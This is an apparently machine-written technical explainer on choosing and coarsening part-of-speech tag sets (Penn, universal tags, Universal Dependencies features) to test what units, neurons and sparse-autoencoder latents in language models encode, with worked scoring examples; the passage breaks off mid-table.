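# Choosing a part-of-speech tag set, and how fine to make it, when testing what units in a language model encode

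## How a part-of-speech tag becomes a test of a unit

A part-of-speech tag is a label, such as "noun" or "verb", that records the grammatical class of a word in its sentence. Linguists have tagged large bodies of text by hand, and software can now tag new text with few errors. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers began using these tags to study what happens inside neural networks that process language. They ran a network over tagged text, recorded the output of one small component, or unit, at every word, and compared the outputs with the tags. A unit that is active on nouns and inactive on all other words is plausibly a noun detector, or something close to one.

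How closely a unit appears to match a tag depends partly on the tag set. Suppose a unit is active on every plural noun and nothing else. It matches perfectly if the tag set has a separate tag for plural nouns, but only moderately well if all nouns share one tag, because it misses every singular noun.

### Units, activations and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each position in that list is a neuron, and the number in that position is the neuron's activation at that token. Over a text of a million tokens, each neuron has a million activations.

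*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that turns the network's input into a single number, which includes neurons, directions in the space of activations, and the latents of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of latents, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original list from them. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that a latent responds to only one.

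### From a label to a row of zeros and ones

Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) generalized the comparison in *DeepBase*. They had noticed that many studies followed the same procedure, each with hundreds of lines of its own code, and they built a system to run it on any network. The user supplies a hypothesis function h, which expresses what a unit might be detecting. For a record d of n symbols (characters, words or pixels), a unit u returns a vector u(d) of n numbers. The only restriction on h is that it must also return a vector h(d) of n numbers. The user also picks an affinity measure, which scores how closely u(d) and h(d) agree over the whole dataset.

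Their running example is a network that completes database queries one character at a time. To test whether a unit detects the keyword SELECT, they write a hypothesis function that returns 1 on each of the keyword's six characters and 0 on all others. Such a function can also return larger numbers, such as the depth of nested brackets or a count of the characters so far. For parts of speech, a tagger or a hand-annotated text supplies the labels, and the function only has to turn them into numbers.

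The example below uses the sentence "They buy and sell books." to show how a part-of-speech tag becomes a test of a unit. The labels come from *CoNLL-U Format*, the file format description published by Universal Dependencies, an international project that annotates many languages under one scheme. The project's coarse universal tags (UPOS) form a fixed list of 17, according to its *Morphology* guidelines. The Penn tags are a finer set for English, and the features record properties such as number and tense. The activations in the last row are invented.

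| | They | buy | and | sell | books | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal tag | PRON | VERB | CCONJ | VERB | NOUN | PUNCT |
| Penn tag | PRP | VBP | CC | VBP | NNS | . |
| Features | Case=Nom, Number=Plur | Number=Plur, Person=3, Tense=Pres | none | Number=Plur, Person=3, Tense=Pres | Number=Plur | none |
| Signal for VERB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal for NOUN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
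| Signal for NNS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Signal for Number=Plur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the unit | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

NOUN and NNS give identical signals here because the only noun is plural. They differ on another example from the same page, "I have no clue." The word "clue" is a NOUN with the Penn tag NN, so the NOUN signal is 1 on that word and the NNS signal is 0. The Number=Plur signal spans several parts of speech, and in the first example it is 1 on a pronoun, two verbs and a noun.

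Each row of zeros and ones is a one-vs-rest indicator, which gives each tag its own yes-or-no test. Alternatively, a single multi-class signal can hold all the tags (PRON, VERB, CCONJ, VERB, NOUN, PUNCT), with an integer code for each tag if the software needs numbers. The order of these codes is arbitrary, so renumbering the tags would change the correlation between codes and activations. A multi-class signal therefore makes sense only with a measure that treats labels as categories, such as mutual information, or with a classifier that picks one tag for each word. Such a classifier divides a fixed total probability among the tags, so the result for one tag depends on which others are in the tag set.

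Researchers use both forms. Sellam and colleagues describe how to split a set of labels into a 0/1 function for each label, but in part of their translation experiment they used the tagger's output without splitting it. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports a one-vs-rest classifier for each part of speech, on sparse autoencoder latents from Meta's Llama-3-8B. Its labels come from GUM, an English text collection annotated with Universal Dependencies.

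Before scoring, the researcher also has to match tags to tokens, because taggers label words, while a model's tokenizer may split "misappropriated" into three or four tokens. The researcher can copy the word's tag to every token, as the SELECT function does with characters, or reduce the activations to one number per word by taking the last token's activation, the average or the maximum. This choice can change a unit's score. For example, a unit that is active only on the last token of plural nouns, which contains the "s", gets full recall if only the last token counts but lower recall if every token does.

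One token can also correspond to two tags, because Universal Dependencies tags syntactic words, and one written form may contain two of them. Spanish "al", for example, combines the preposition "a" and the article "el", and has no tag of its own. Whoever runs the test has to decide whether to count such a token as a preposition, an article, both or neither.

### The scores

Precision, recall, F1 and intersection over union need a yes-or-no activation, so the researcher sets a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a top fraction of the activations as active, such as the top 5%, and tune that fraction on a small set of units. A latent is exactly zero on most tokens, so zero is a natural choice of threshold.

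With the unit as a detector of the tag, every token then falls into one of four groups. It is a true positive (TP) if the unit is active and the signal is 1, a false positive (FP) if the unit is active and the signal is 0, a false negative (FN) if the unit is inactive and the signal is 1, and a true negative (TN) if the unit is inactive and the signal is 0. The scores are ratios of these counts:

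$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}\qquad\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the unit's active tokens that carry the tag, and recall is the share of tagged tokens on which the unit is active. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is the number of tokens that are both active and tagged divided by the number that are active, tagged, or both. Since F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), F1 and IoU always rank hypotheses the same way.

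The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random token with the tag has a higher activation than a random token without it, with ties counting half. If $a_i$ is the activation at token i, $h_i$ the signal there, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of tokens with and without the tag, then

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,h_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,h_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_i>a_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]\Big)$$

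A unit unrelated to the tag gets about 0.5.

Researchers define these scores in opposite ways, so it helps to check which convention each paper uses before comparing results. Oikarinen and colleagues, who point out this conflict, treat the activation as the truth and the label as the prediction. Their "recall" is therefore precision here, their "precision" is recall, and the AUC above is their "inverse AUC".

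Correlation (Pearson's r) uses the size of each activation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

When the signal holds only zeros and ones, this simplifies to

$$r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_a}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the unit's mean activations on tokens with and without the tag, $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of all its activations, and p is the prevalence of the tag, its share of all tokens. So r depends on how common the tag is as well as on how differently the unit behaves on it.

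Mutual information measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the activation. With A for the activation, sorted into bins (often just active and inactive), and H for the label, it is

$$I(A;H)=\sum_{a}\sum_{h} p(a,h)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,h)}{p(a)\,p(h)}$$

This measure is zero only when the unit's activation and the label are statistically independent, and it works with both binary and multi-class labels. It ignores the direction of the association, so a unit that is silent on verbs and active everywhere else gets the same value as one that is active only on verbs.

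Mutual information also gives low scores to rarely active units, because it cannot exceed the entropy of the unit's own activity. A unit that is active on 1% of tokens gets at most 0.08 bits, even if it detects a tag without error. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) similarly notes that a neuron in a classifier may single out one class sharply and still have low mutual information with the class label, especially when there are many classes.

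With a threshold of 0.5, the invented unit is active on "buy", "sell" and "books". Its scores are:

| Score | VERB | NOUN | Number=Plur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The unit fits the plural label better by F1 and IoU, but it fits the verb label better by correlation, because its two largest activations fall on the verbs. The two labels tie on AUC and mutual information. Six tokens are too few to settle the question, but the same disagreement can arise on a million, so a claim that a unit "encodes verbs" means little unless the reader knows which labels and which score were used.

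All of these measures compare one unit with one signal. Sellam and colleagues call them independent measures and distinguish them from joint measures, in which a classifier (usually logistic regression) predicts the signal from many units at once. The classifier's F1 score measures how well the whole group of units predicts the signal. The only result for an individual unit is its coefficient, which would change if the group contained different units.

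### Two meanings of "selectivity"

A selective unit, in the sense that matters most here, is one that is active on the tokens of a category and inactive on others, by some stated score. This usage comes from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, applied it to artificial networks. They averaged each unit's activation over the examples of each class, took the highest class mean $\mu_{max}$, and compared it with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

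$$\text{selectivity index}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

If no activation is negative, the index runs from 0, when no class stands out, to 1, when the unit is active for only one class. For the invented unit and the universal tags, VERB has the highest mean activation at 1.8 and the other four tags average 0.3, so the index is 0.71.

Morcos and colleagues warned that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity index. They repeated their analyses with mutual information and got similar results. The 2018 paper on cumulative ablation proposes an information-theoretic counterpart, "KL selectivity", which is also high when a unit separates a group of classes from the rest. A unit that responds to every kind of noun does this when the tag set has several noun tags.

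Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use "selectivity" differently, to describe a property of a probe, the classifier that a researcher trains to predict labels from a model's activations. A powerful enough probe can score well by memorising which tag goes with which word. To measure this, they gave every word type a tag drawn at random from the 45 Penn tags, in proportion to their frequency. They then trained the same probe to predict these random tags, which it can do well only by memorising them.

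Their selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the arbitrary ones. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on arbitrary tags, a difference of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points. The two probes tag almost equally well, but memorisation could account for far more of the second probe's accuracy. "Control gap" is a less confusing name for this difference, and it leaves "selective" free to describe units.

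### An early test on a translation model

In the DeepBase paper, Sellam and colleagues tried their system on a network that translates English into German. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent design that transformers have since replaced in most language work, so its results are dated, but the experiment still shows the whole procedure in use. The encoder, the half of the network that reads the English sentence, had two layers of 500 units each. The Stanford CoreNLP tagger labelled the words with 46 tags (42 elsewhere in the paper).

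Sellam and colleagues began by repeating an analysis by Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues, who had shown in 2017 that translation models learn parts of speech as a by-product of translating. They trained a multi-class logistic regression to predict tags from the encoder's activations on 4,823 sentences and computed its precision for each tag. They then ran Belinkov's scripts on the same text. The two sets of precisions correlated at 0.84 across tags.

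That agreement of 0.84 is decent, but the two tools could not load the same network. Each analysed a separately trained model, so the figure reflects differences between the models as well as between the tools. The comparison also omits every tag that covers less than 1.5% of the data. This affects fine tags most, because splitting a category makes its parts rarer.

The next analysis correlated individual units with separate hypotheses, including seven phrase-level categories such as noun phrase. Some units tracked full stops and commas, and one tracked sentence length. An untrained network of the same design had no units with high correlations. A classifier using all 1,000 encoder units could identify full stops even in the untrained network, but it did well on categories such as past-tense verbs, adverbs and numbers only in the trained one.

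Finally, they asked how many units each category needs. They used logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes the coefficients of dispensable units to exactly zero, and counted the units that remained. In layer 1, the upper of the two, the classifier kept 372 units for verbs, 62 for coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or", "but") and 9 for punctuation such as the full stop. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in other translation models, using a different way of counting. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each involved several dozen neurons, while the full stop and wh-adverbs such as "where" needed fewer than 10. The paper also reports that all the adjective tags shared some neurons, while other neurons were specific to comparatives or superlatives.

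The gap between 372 units for verbs and 9 for the full stop may well mean that the network spreads verbs widely and keeps full stops in one place, but it could also reflect how broad the categories are. The full stop is a single character and English has only a handful of coordinating conjunctions, while verbs run to thousands of words in several forms. The Penn inventory has six tags for those forms, and Sellam and colleagues do not specify which of them their "verbs" covers. A classifier that has to recognise infinitives, past tenses and participles under one label may need many units just because the label joins several smaller categories, each of which a few units could detect. The count for each category might fall if verbs were split into six labels, and the 9 might rise if the full stop shared a label with the comma, brackets and quotation marks. These counts don't show whether the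 372 units follow verbs in general or particular verb forms, and finding out means scoring the same units against labels at more than one level of detail.

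## What the three kinds of label distinguish, and why they do not nest

Scoring one unit at several levels of detail is simplest when the levels nest, meaning that every fine category lies wholly inside one coarse category. A researcher can then change the granularity, or how finely the tag set divides the tokens, by merging categories or splitting them again. For example, merging singular and plural nouns gives all common nouns. In English, Penn tags, universal tags and morphological features nearly nest for nouns, but they do not for verbs, prepositions and several other classes, largely because different people designed the three kinds of label for different jobs.

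### The Penn tags, and what their designers left out

The Penn Treebank is a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English, annotated for part of speech by a University of Pennsylvania project between 1989 and 1992. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes its design. The project started from the tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection with 87 simple tags. Brown also allows compound tags, such as PPSS+BEM for "I'm", which bring its total to 187. Other projects had already elaborated the Brown tags, with about 135 tags for the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus and 197 for the London-Lund Corpus. Ideally, these projects wanted a separate tag for every class of words that behaves differently in grammar.

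Marcus and colleagues instead wanted a smaller tag set, because they had statistical models in mind and such models need many examples of each tag. They dropped a distinction wherever a user could recover it from the word itself or from the sentence's parse tree, which the project was also annotating. Brown has special tags for forms of "be", "have" and "do", for instance, while Penn uses VBZ for "is", "has", "does" and "sings" alike. Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions share the tag IN, because the tree shows whether a noun phrase or a clause follows. Subject and object pronouns share PRP for a similar reason. Penn also dropped Brown's "nominal adverb" category, because Brown's annotators had applied it inconsistently, tagging "here" and "then" sometimes as adverbs and sometimes as nominal adverbs, even in identical contexts.

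The Penn designers dropped some distinctions because a user who has the word and the tree can recover them, not because they were unimportant. A one-vs-rest indicator for VBZ includes neither the word nor the tree. A unit active only on "is" and "has" will get low recall on VBZ, although it follows a distinction that the Brown tags would have shown. A poor match to a Penn tag is therefore weak evidence that a unit ignores grammar.

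Penn's tags split a Brown category in one place. Brown has a single tag, VB, for the bare form of a verb, while Penn keeps VB for infinitives and imperatives and adds VBP for the present tense. *A comparative evaluation of modern English corpus grammatical annotation schemes* compares several schemes on the sentence "Select the text you want to protect." In Brown, all three verbs are VB. In Penn, "want" is VBP and the other two are VB. The International Corpus of English (ICE) scheme labels them as an imperative, a present tense and an infinitive. A unit that is active on "select" and "protect" but not on "want" matches Penn's VB exactly. It covers only two of the three verbs in Brown's VB, and it spans two categories in the ICE scheme.

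Penn tags also encode a word's function in the sentence where possible. Brown has one tag for every use of "both". In Penn it is a predeterminer (PDT) in "both the boys", an adverb (RB) in "the boys both", a plural noun (NNS) in "both of the boys" and a coordinating conjunction (CC) in "both boys and girls". Marcus and colleagues let annotators who could not decide on one tag give a word two, usually from a few recurring pairs such as adjective or past participle. A hypothesis function that reads such a corpus needs a rule for words with two tags.

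Papers report 36, 45, 46 or 48 Penn tags, depending on which punctuation tags and later additions they include. All of these counts include the same 36 tags for words. Marcus and colleagues list 12 more for punctuation and currency signs, five of them for quotation marks, which makes 48. Later versions have only two tags for quotation marks, one opening and one closing, which reduces the total to 45, the figure in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Universal Dependencies' conversion table, *Tagset en::penn*, also has 48 tags, but these are the usual 45 plus AFX for affixes, HYPH for hyphens and NIL. The 46 tags in the DeepBase translation experiment are probably the 45 with one such addition.

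The choice between 36 tags and the larger totals affects results because only the larger totals include punctuation. Full stops and commas are among the easiest things to find in a network, so an average over 45 tags may look better than an average over the 36 word tags from the same model.

### From 12 universal tags to 17

Petrov, Das and McDonald (2011), in *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset*, wanted to compare taggers across languages. They argued that it is meaningless to call one language harder to tag than another if the tag sets differ. The treebanks they collected had from 11 tags (Russian) to 294 (one of the two Chinese treebanks). They proposed 12 categories: nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns, determiners, adpositions (prepositions and postpositions), numerals, conjunctions, particles, punctuation and a category for everything else. They then mapped the tags of 25 treebanks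 in 22 languages to these categories.

The 12 tags have no definitions beyond these mappings. In English, the six Penn verb tags and MD (modal verbs) all become VERB, and the four noun tags become NOUN. Each Penn tag has exactly one universal tag, so the two sets nest perfectly, but this also produces some odd results. For example, Penn tags the word "to" as TO whether it marks an infinitive or is a preposition. The mapping turns every TO into a particle, including the preposition in "to Mexico".

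Universal Dependencies later expanded the set to 17, the UPOS tags. It added tags for proper nouns (PROPN), auxiliaries (AUX), subordinating conjunctions (SCONJ), interjections (INTJ) and symbols (SYM). (Smith and Eisner had already made an unrelated 17-tag reduction of the Penn set in 2005, which many papers on unsupervised tagging used, so "17 coarse tags" in an older paper may not mean UPOS.)

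The expansion also changed what a universal tag is. Universal Dependencies' *Tagset conversion tables to universal tags and features* explains that UPOS tags have their own definitions and are not simply groups of a treebank's original tags. In *Universal Dependencies*, de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021) set out the theory behind these definitions, which is that a tag should reflect how a word regularly behaves, not an exceptional use in one sentence. "Healthy" therefore stays an adjective in "the healthy", even though it heads a noun phrase there. This is close to the opposite of Penn's policy on "both". De Marneffe and colleagues argue that a tag that simply followed from syntactic function would add no information to the syntactic annotation.

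They make exceptions for words whose uses differ too much. For example, "that" is a pronoun in "the candidates that compete" and a subordinating conjunction in "we discovered that the kings were here".

As a result, the 17 tags are not a refinement of the 12 either. The "up" of "buck up" is a particle in the 2011 set and an adposition (ADP) in UPOS. "Not" is an adverb in the 2011 set and a particle in UPOS. "Because" was an adposition in 2011, like everything else tagged IN, and is now a subordinating conjunction (SCONJ).

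### Converting Penn tags to UPOS

The table below follows Universal Dependencies' *POS tags*, the project's guidelines for English, with the current name CCONJ for coordinating conjunctions.

| Penn tags | UPOS | What decides, if the result varies |
|---|---|---|
| NN, NNS (common nouns) | NOUN | "%" becomes SYM |
| NNP, NNPS (proper nouns) | PROPN | |
| VB, VBD, VBG, VBN, VBP, VBZ (verbs) | VERB or AUX | whether a form of "be", "have", "do" or "get" is an auxiliary |
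| MD (modals) | AUX | |
| JJ, JJR, JJS (adjectives) | ADJ | |
| RB (adverbs) | ADV or PART | "not" and its short forms are PART |
| RBR, RBS, WRB (other adverbs) | ADV | |
| IN (prepositions, conjunctions) | ADP or SCONJ | whether a noun phrase or a clause follows |
| RP (verb particles) | ADP | |
| TO ("to") | PART or ADP | infinitive marker or preposition |
| DT, PDT, WDT (determiners) | DET or PRON | whether the word modifies a noun or stands alone |
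| PRP, WP and their possessives, EX ("there") | PRON | |
| CC (coordinating conjunctions) | CCONJ | |
| CD (cardinal numbers) | NUM | |
| POS (possessive 's) | PART | |
| UH (interjections) | INTJ | |
| FW, LS (foreign words, list markers) | X | |
| SYM, currency signs | SYM | |
| Punctuation tags | PUNCT | |

Most rows have only one outcome, and a short word list is enough to resolve "not" and "%". The rows for verbs, IN and determiners depend on the syntax of the sentence. "Since" has the Penn tag IN in both "since Monday" and "since you asked", so neither the word nor the tag shows that it is ADP in the first and SCONJ in the second. Likewise, "this" is tagged DT in both "this book" and "this is mine", but it is a determiner in the first and a pronoun in the second.

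The verbs matter most in practice because they are so common. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* include counts for the English Web Treebank (EWT), a collection of web text with about a quarter of a million tokens:

| Word, in all its forms | AUX | VERB |
|---|---|---|
| be | 9,036 | 463 |
| have | 1,608 | 1,662 |
| do | 1,187 | 619 |
| get | 44 | 740 |

"Have" is split almost evenly between AUX and VERB, so guessing from the word alone would be wrong about half the time. The four words account for 11,875 of the 15,925 AUX tokens, or three quarters. The rest are mostly modals, which Penn tags separately. Another 27,888 tokens are tagged VERB, so about 30% of the tokens under the six Penn verb tags are auxiliaries in UPOS. A researcher who renames all six tags VERB gets a category about 43% larger than the treebank's own VERB category.

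Ready-made conversions don't remove the problem. The *Tagset en::penn* table maps every modal to VERB, every possessive pronoun to DET and every IN to ADP, none of which matches the English guidelines. Its makers generated it automatically from the tags alone and describe it as an approximation. A researcher could still easily use it, report results for "UPOS", and compare them with results from another paper whose UPOS labels came from a treebank.

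In GUM, the English treebank behind the 2026 study of Llama-3-8B latents, annotators assign the fine, Penn-style tags by hand, and software derives the coarse UPOS tags and the features from other annotation, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM*. GUCorpling, which maintains the treebank, specifies that the derivation uses the Penn-style tags together with other hand annotations. The coarse labels depend on the syntax as well as on the fine labels.

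Definitions also change between releases. An older version of Universal Dependencies' *AUX* page for English reports 6,553 uses of "be" tagged VERB and 2,940 tagged AUX, nearly the reverse of the current counts. The counts for "have" and "will" hardly differ between versions, so probably the text is much the same and the treatment of "be" changed. De Marneffe and colleagues tag the "are" in "The houses are new" as AUX, although the sentence has no other verb. A unit active on this linking use of "be" would have counted as a partial verb detector under the old labels, but would count as an auxiliary detector now.

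### Features that cut across parts of speech

Morphological features do not nest under parts of speech. De Marneffe and colleagues allow any feature value to occur with any UPOS tag, and leave restrictions to be set for each language. English marks Number on nouns and verbs, and Czech also marks it on adjectives. PronType, which records whether a word is interrogative, indefinite and so on, groups "who" (a pronoun), "which" (a determiner) and "where" (an adverb) as interrogatives.

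Inflectional features vary between forms of the same word, as Number does in "book" and "books", while lexical features stay the same for all forms. Both kinds of feature belong to the word that expresses them. Swedish "husen" ("the houses") has Definite=Def because its ending expresses definiteness. In English, "the" has this feature and "houses" has no value for it. A unit that is consistently active on English nouns in definite phrases therefore matches no feature of those nouns.

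Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* show how widely the Number feature is used in EWT. In the table, Ptan stands for *plurale tantum*, a noun such as "clothes" that has no ordinary singular. The totals include tokens with and without a Number value.

| UPOS | All tokens | Number=Plur | Number=Sing | Number=Ptan | No Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 43,075 | 10,112 | 32,711 | 252 | 0 |
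| VERB | 27,888 | 2,403 | 7,086 | 0 | 18,399 |
| PRON | 23,067 | 4,187 | 12,718 | 0 | 6,162 |
| DET | 20,096 | 287 | 1,115 | 0 | 18,694 |
| PROPN | 16,571 | 723 | 15,841 | 7 | 0 |
| AUX | 15,925 | 2,227 | 7,419 | 0 | 6,279 |
| SYM | 940 | 1 | 96 | 0 | 843 |

Common nouns (NOUN) make up about 17% of all tokens, verbs 11%, and plurals (Number=Plur) 8%. Of the 19,940 plural tokens, about half are common nouns, a fifth are pronouns such as "they", and nearly a quarter are verbs and auxiliaries. A unit that is active on exactly the 10,112 plural common nouns has perfect precision against both labels, but its recall is 0.23 against NOUN and 0.51 against Number=Plur. Neither label describes the unit well, because NOUN also covers singular nouns and Number=Plur also covers words such as "they", "these" and "are".

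For English verbs, the Number feature often records something that the word's form does not show. Two thirds of the tokens tagged VERB have no Number. Among those that do, "have", "had", "want", "need" and "know" all appear under both Sing and Plur, because the value depends on the subject. "Had" is singular in "she had" and plural in "they had", so a unit that responds to the word alone cannot separate the two. A unit deeper in a model could, because the subject usually comes before the verb, but it would be responding to the subject rather than to anything in the verb.

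"You" causes a similar problem, and the treebanks label it differently. EWT gives it no Number value, while GUM marks each "you" as singular or plural, according to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for GUM. As a result, 86% of pronouns have a Number value in GUM but only 73% in EWT. The hypothesis function "1 on Number=Plur" therefore picks out different words in the two treebanks, even though both are English and follow the same scheme.

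Older releases also differ. The *Tagset en::penn* table marks Number on verbs only for VBZ, and an earlier Universal Dependencies guideline for English gave Number=Plur to every noun tagged NNS or NNPS and did not mark pluralia tantum. Under the current labels, words such as "troops" and "clothes" do not have Number=Plur, although they are plural in form and would normally be tagged NNS. Even NNS, which seems equivalent to "NOUN and Number=Plur", does not match it on a few hundred tokens in EWT.

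UniMorph (Universal Morphology) also has a universal list of features. De Marneffe and colleagues describe the Universal Dependencies list as in line with UniMorph, and *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (2018) presents a mapping from one to the other. The main difference for testing units is that UniMorph labels word forms in lists, while Universal Dependencies labels tokens in sentences. "Walked" has two UniMorph entries, one as a past tense and one as a past participle. Someone who wants a hypothesis signal from UniMorph has to work out which entry applies to each "walked" in the text.

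UniMorph treats all the features of a form as one label, and a researcher can do the same with the features of Universal Dependencies. The result is a feature bundle, such as "Number=Sing, Person=3, Tense=Pres". Every token has exactly one bundle, just as it has one tag, so bundles divide a text without overlap. Single features can overlap, since "has" is labelled Number=Sing, Person=3 and Tense=Pres at the same time.

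### Which categories contain which

Two categories are ordered if every token of one is also in the other. When they share some tokens but each also has tokens of its own, neither is the finer one. An inventory with such pairs has only a partial order. For nouns it looks like this, with "%" and the pluralia tantum left aside:

```
NOUN in the 12-tag set
├── NOUN in UPOS
│   ├── NN    book
│   └── NNS   books        also in Number=Plur
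└── PROPN in UPOS
    ├── NNP   Japan
    └── NNPS  Americans    also in Number=Plur

Number=Plur
├── nouns                  books, Americans
├── pronouns, determiners  they, these
└── verbs, auxiliaries     have, are (with a plural subject)
```

The fine and coarse tags form a proper hierarchy, in which the fine tags NN and NNS merge into the coarse tag NOUN. But NNS also falls under the feature Number=Plur, which only partly overlaps with NOUN. In EWT, 10,112 tokens are both NOUN and Number=Plur, 32,963 are NOUN but not Number=Plur, and 9,828 are Number=Plur but not NOUN. So "one step coarser than plural common nouns" can mean all common nouns or all plurals, and a unit may fit one and not the other.

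Verbs have more ways to go. The *Tagset en::penn* table assigns tense and verb form to the Penn tags as follows:

| | Tense=Past | Tense=Pres |
|---|---|---|
| VerbForm=Fin (finite) | VBD: sang | VBP: sing; VBZ: sings |
| VerbForm=Part (participle) | VBN: sung | VBG: singing |

VB, the infinitive, has no tense and lies outside the grid. Merging the tags in a column joins "sang" with "sung", and merging those in a row joins "sang" with "sings". Both merges produce a reasonable category coarser than VBD, and neither category contains the other. If a unit responds to more than past-tense forms, testing it against VERB alone will not show whether it also responds to participles or to other finite verbs.

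UPOS divides verbs differently from this grid, because each cell contains both main verbs and auxiliaries. VBZ includes "sings", which UPOS tags VERB, and the "has" of "has sung", which it tags AUX, so neither VBZ nor VERB contains the other. Only the 12-tag set puts all six verb tags and the modals under a single tag, VERB.

For this reason, UPOS is not a pure coarsening of the Penn tags. A researcher who needs levels that nest can use the 12-tag mapping for English, or combine each token's Penn and UPOS tags into one label, so that VBZ splits into VBZ-VERB and VBZ-AUX. Every combined label lies inside one Penn tag and one UPOS tag. The combined labels are rarer, but they make comparisons between levels safe. For example, the rule that splitting a label never lowers its mutual information with a unit holds only when the categories nest.

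### How large a tag set should be

People who build taggers argued about the size of tag sets long before anyone tested neurons. *A comparative evaluation of modern English corpus grammatical annotation schemes* considers a less "delicate" annotation sufficient for many applications, such as detecting grammatical errors in word-processed text. Fewer tags also give a statistical model more examples of each, which was part of the Penn project's reasoning.

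An experiment by Petrov and colleagues complicates the case for small tag sets. They compared three ways of training and testing the same tagger on each of 25 treebanks. On English, it was 96.7% accurate with the original 45 tags and 96.8% accurate when trained and tested on the 12 universal tags. When they trained it on the 45 tags and converted its output to the 12, it was 97.7% accurate. On every treebank, this third method was at least as accurate as training on the 12 tags directly. They attribute this to the tagger's use of neighbouring tags, which predict each other less well when they are coarse. So training on fine distinctions can help even when only coarse categories are needed, and a coarse category is not necessarily easier for a model to learn.

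In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Christopher Manning, who later co-wrote the 2021 article on Universal Dependencies, argued that better learning methods would improve English taggers little and that the largest gains would come from defining the categories in the data better. He also doubted that a small set of categories can capture every word. Conventions can make annotators label a borderline word consistently, but they have little linguistic basis. When a unit doesn't match the labels on such words, the mismatch may reflect only a convention.

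The Penn tags were a basis for parsing English, and the universal tags were a means of comparing languages. Universal Dependencies describes many languages with one scheme of tags, features and syntactic relations. Researchers often use these categories as guesses about what a neural network represents, although nobody chose them for that purpose. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, grouped the representations in each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, into 600 clusters. They matched a cluster to a Penn tag if at least 95% of its words had that tag, and 17.6% of BERT's clusters matched one. A cluster split equally between singular nouns (NN) and plural nouns (NNS) matches neither Penn tag, although it would match the universal tag NOUN. Some of the remaining 82.4% may therefore be grammatical clusters that no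 single Penn tag covers.

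## What merging and splitting do to each score

Merging two tags changes which tokens carry the label but does not change the unit's activations, so a researcher can work out from a few counts whether a score will rise or fall. The direction depends on which score is used, and some scores are biased towards broad or narrow labels regardless of what the unit responds to.

An invented text of 1,000 tokens has 130 singular nouns (NN), 60 plural nouns (NNS) and no proper nouns. Another 40 tokens are plural but not nouns, such as "they", so the feature Number=Plur covers 100 tokens. Unit A is active on 60 tokens: 55 plural nouns, 3 singular nouns and 2 plural pronouns. Unit B is active on 180 tokens: 122 singular nouns, 55 plural nouns and 3 tokens of other kinds. Unit A is evidently close to a detector of plural nouns, and unit B to a detector of all common nouns.

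| Unit | Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | NNS | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| A | NOUN | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| A | Number=Plur | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| B | NN | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| B | NNS | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| B | NOUN | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

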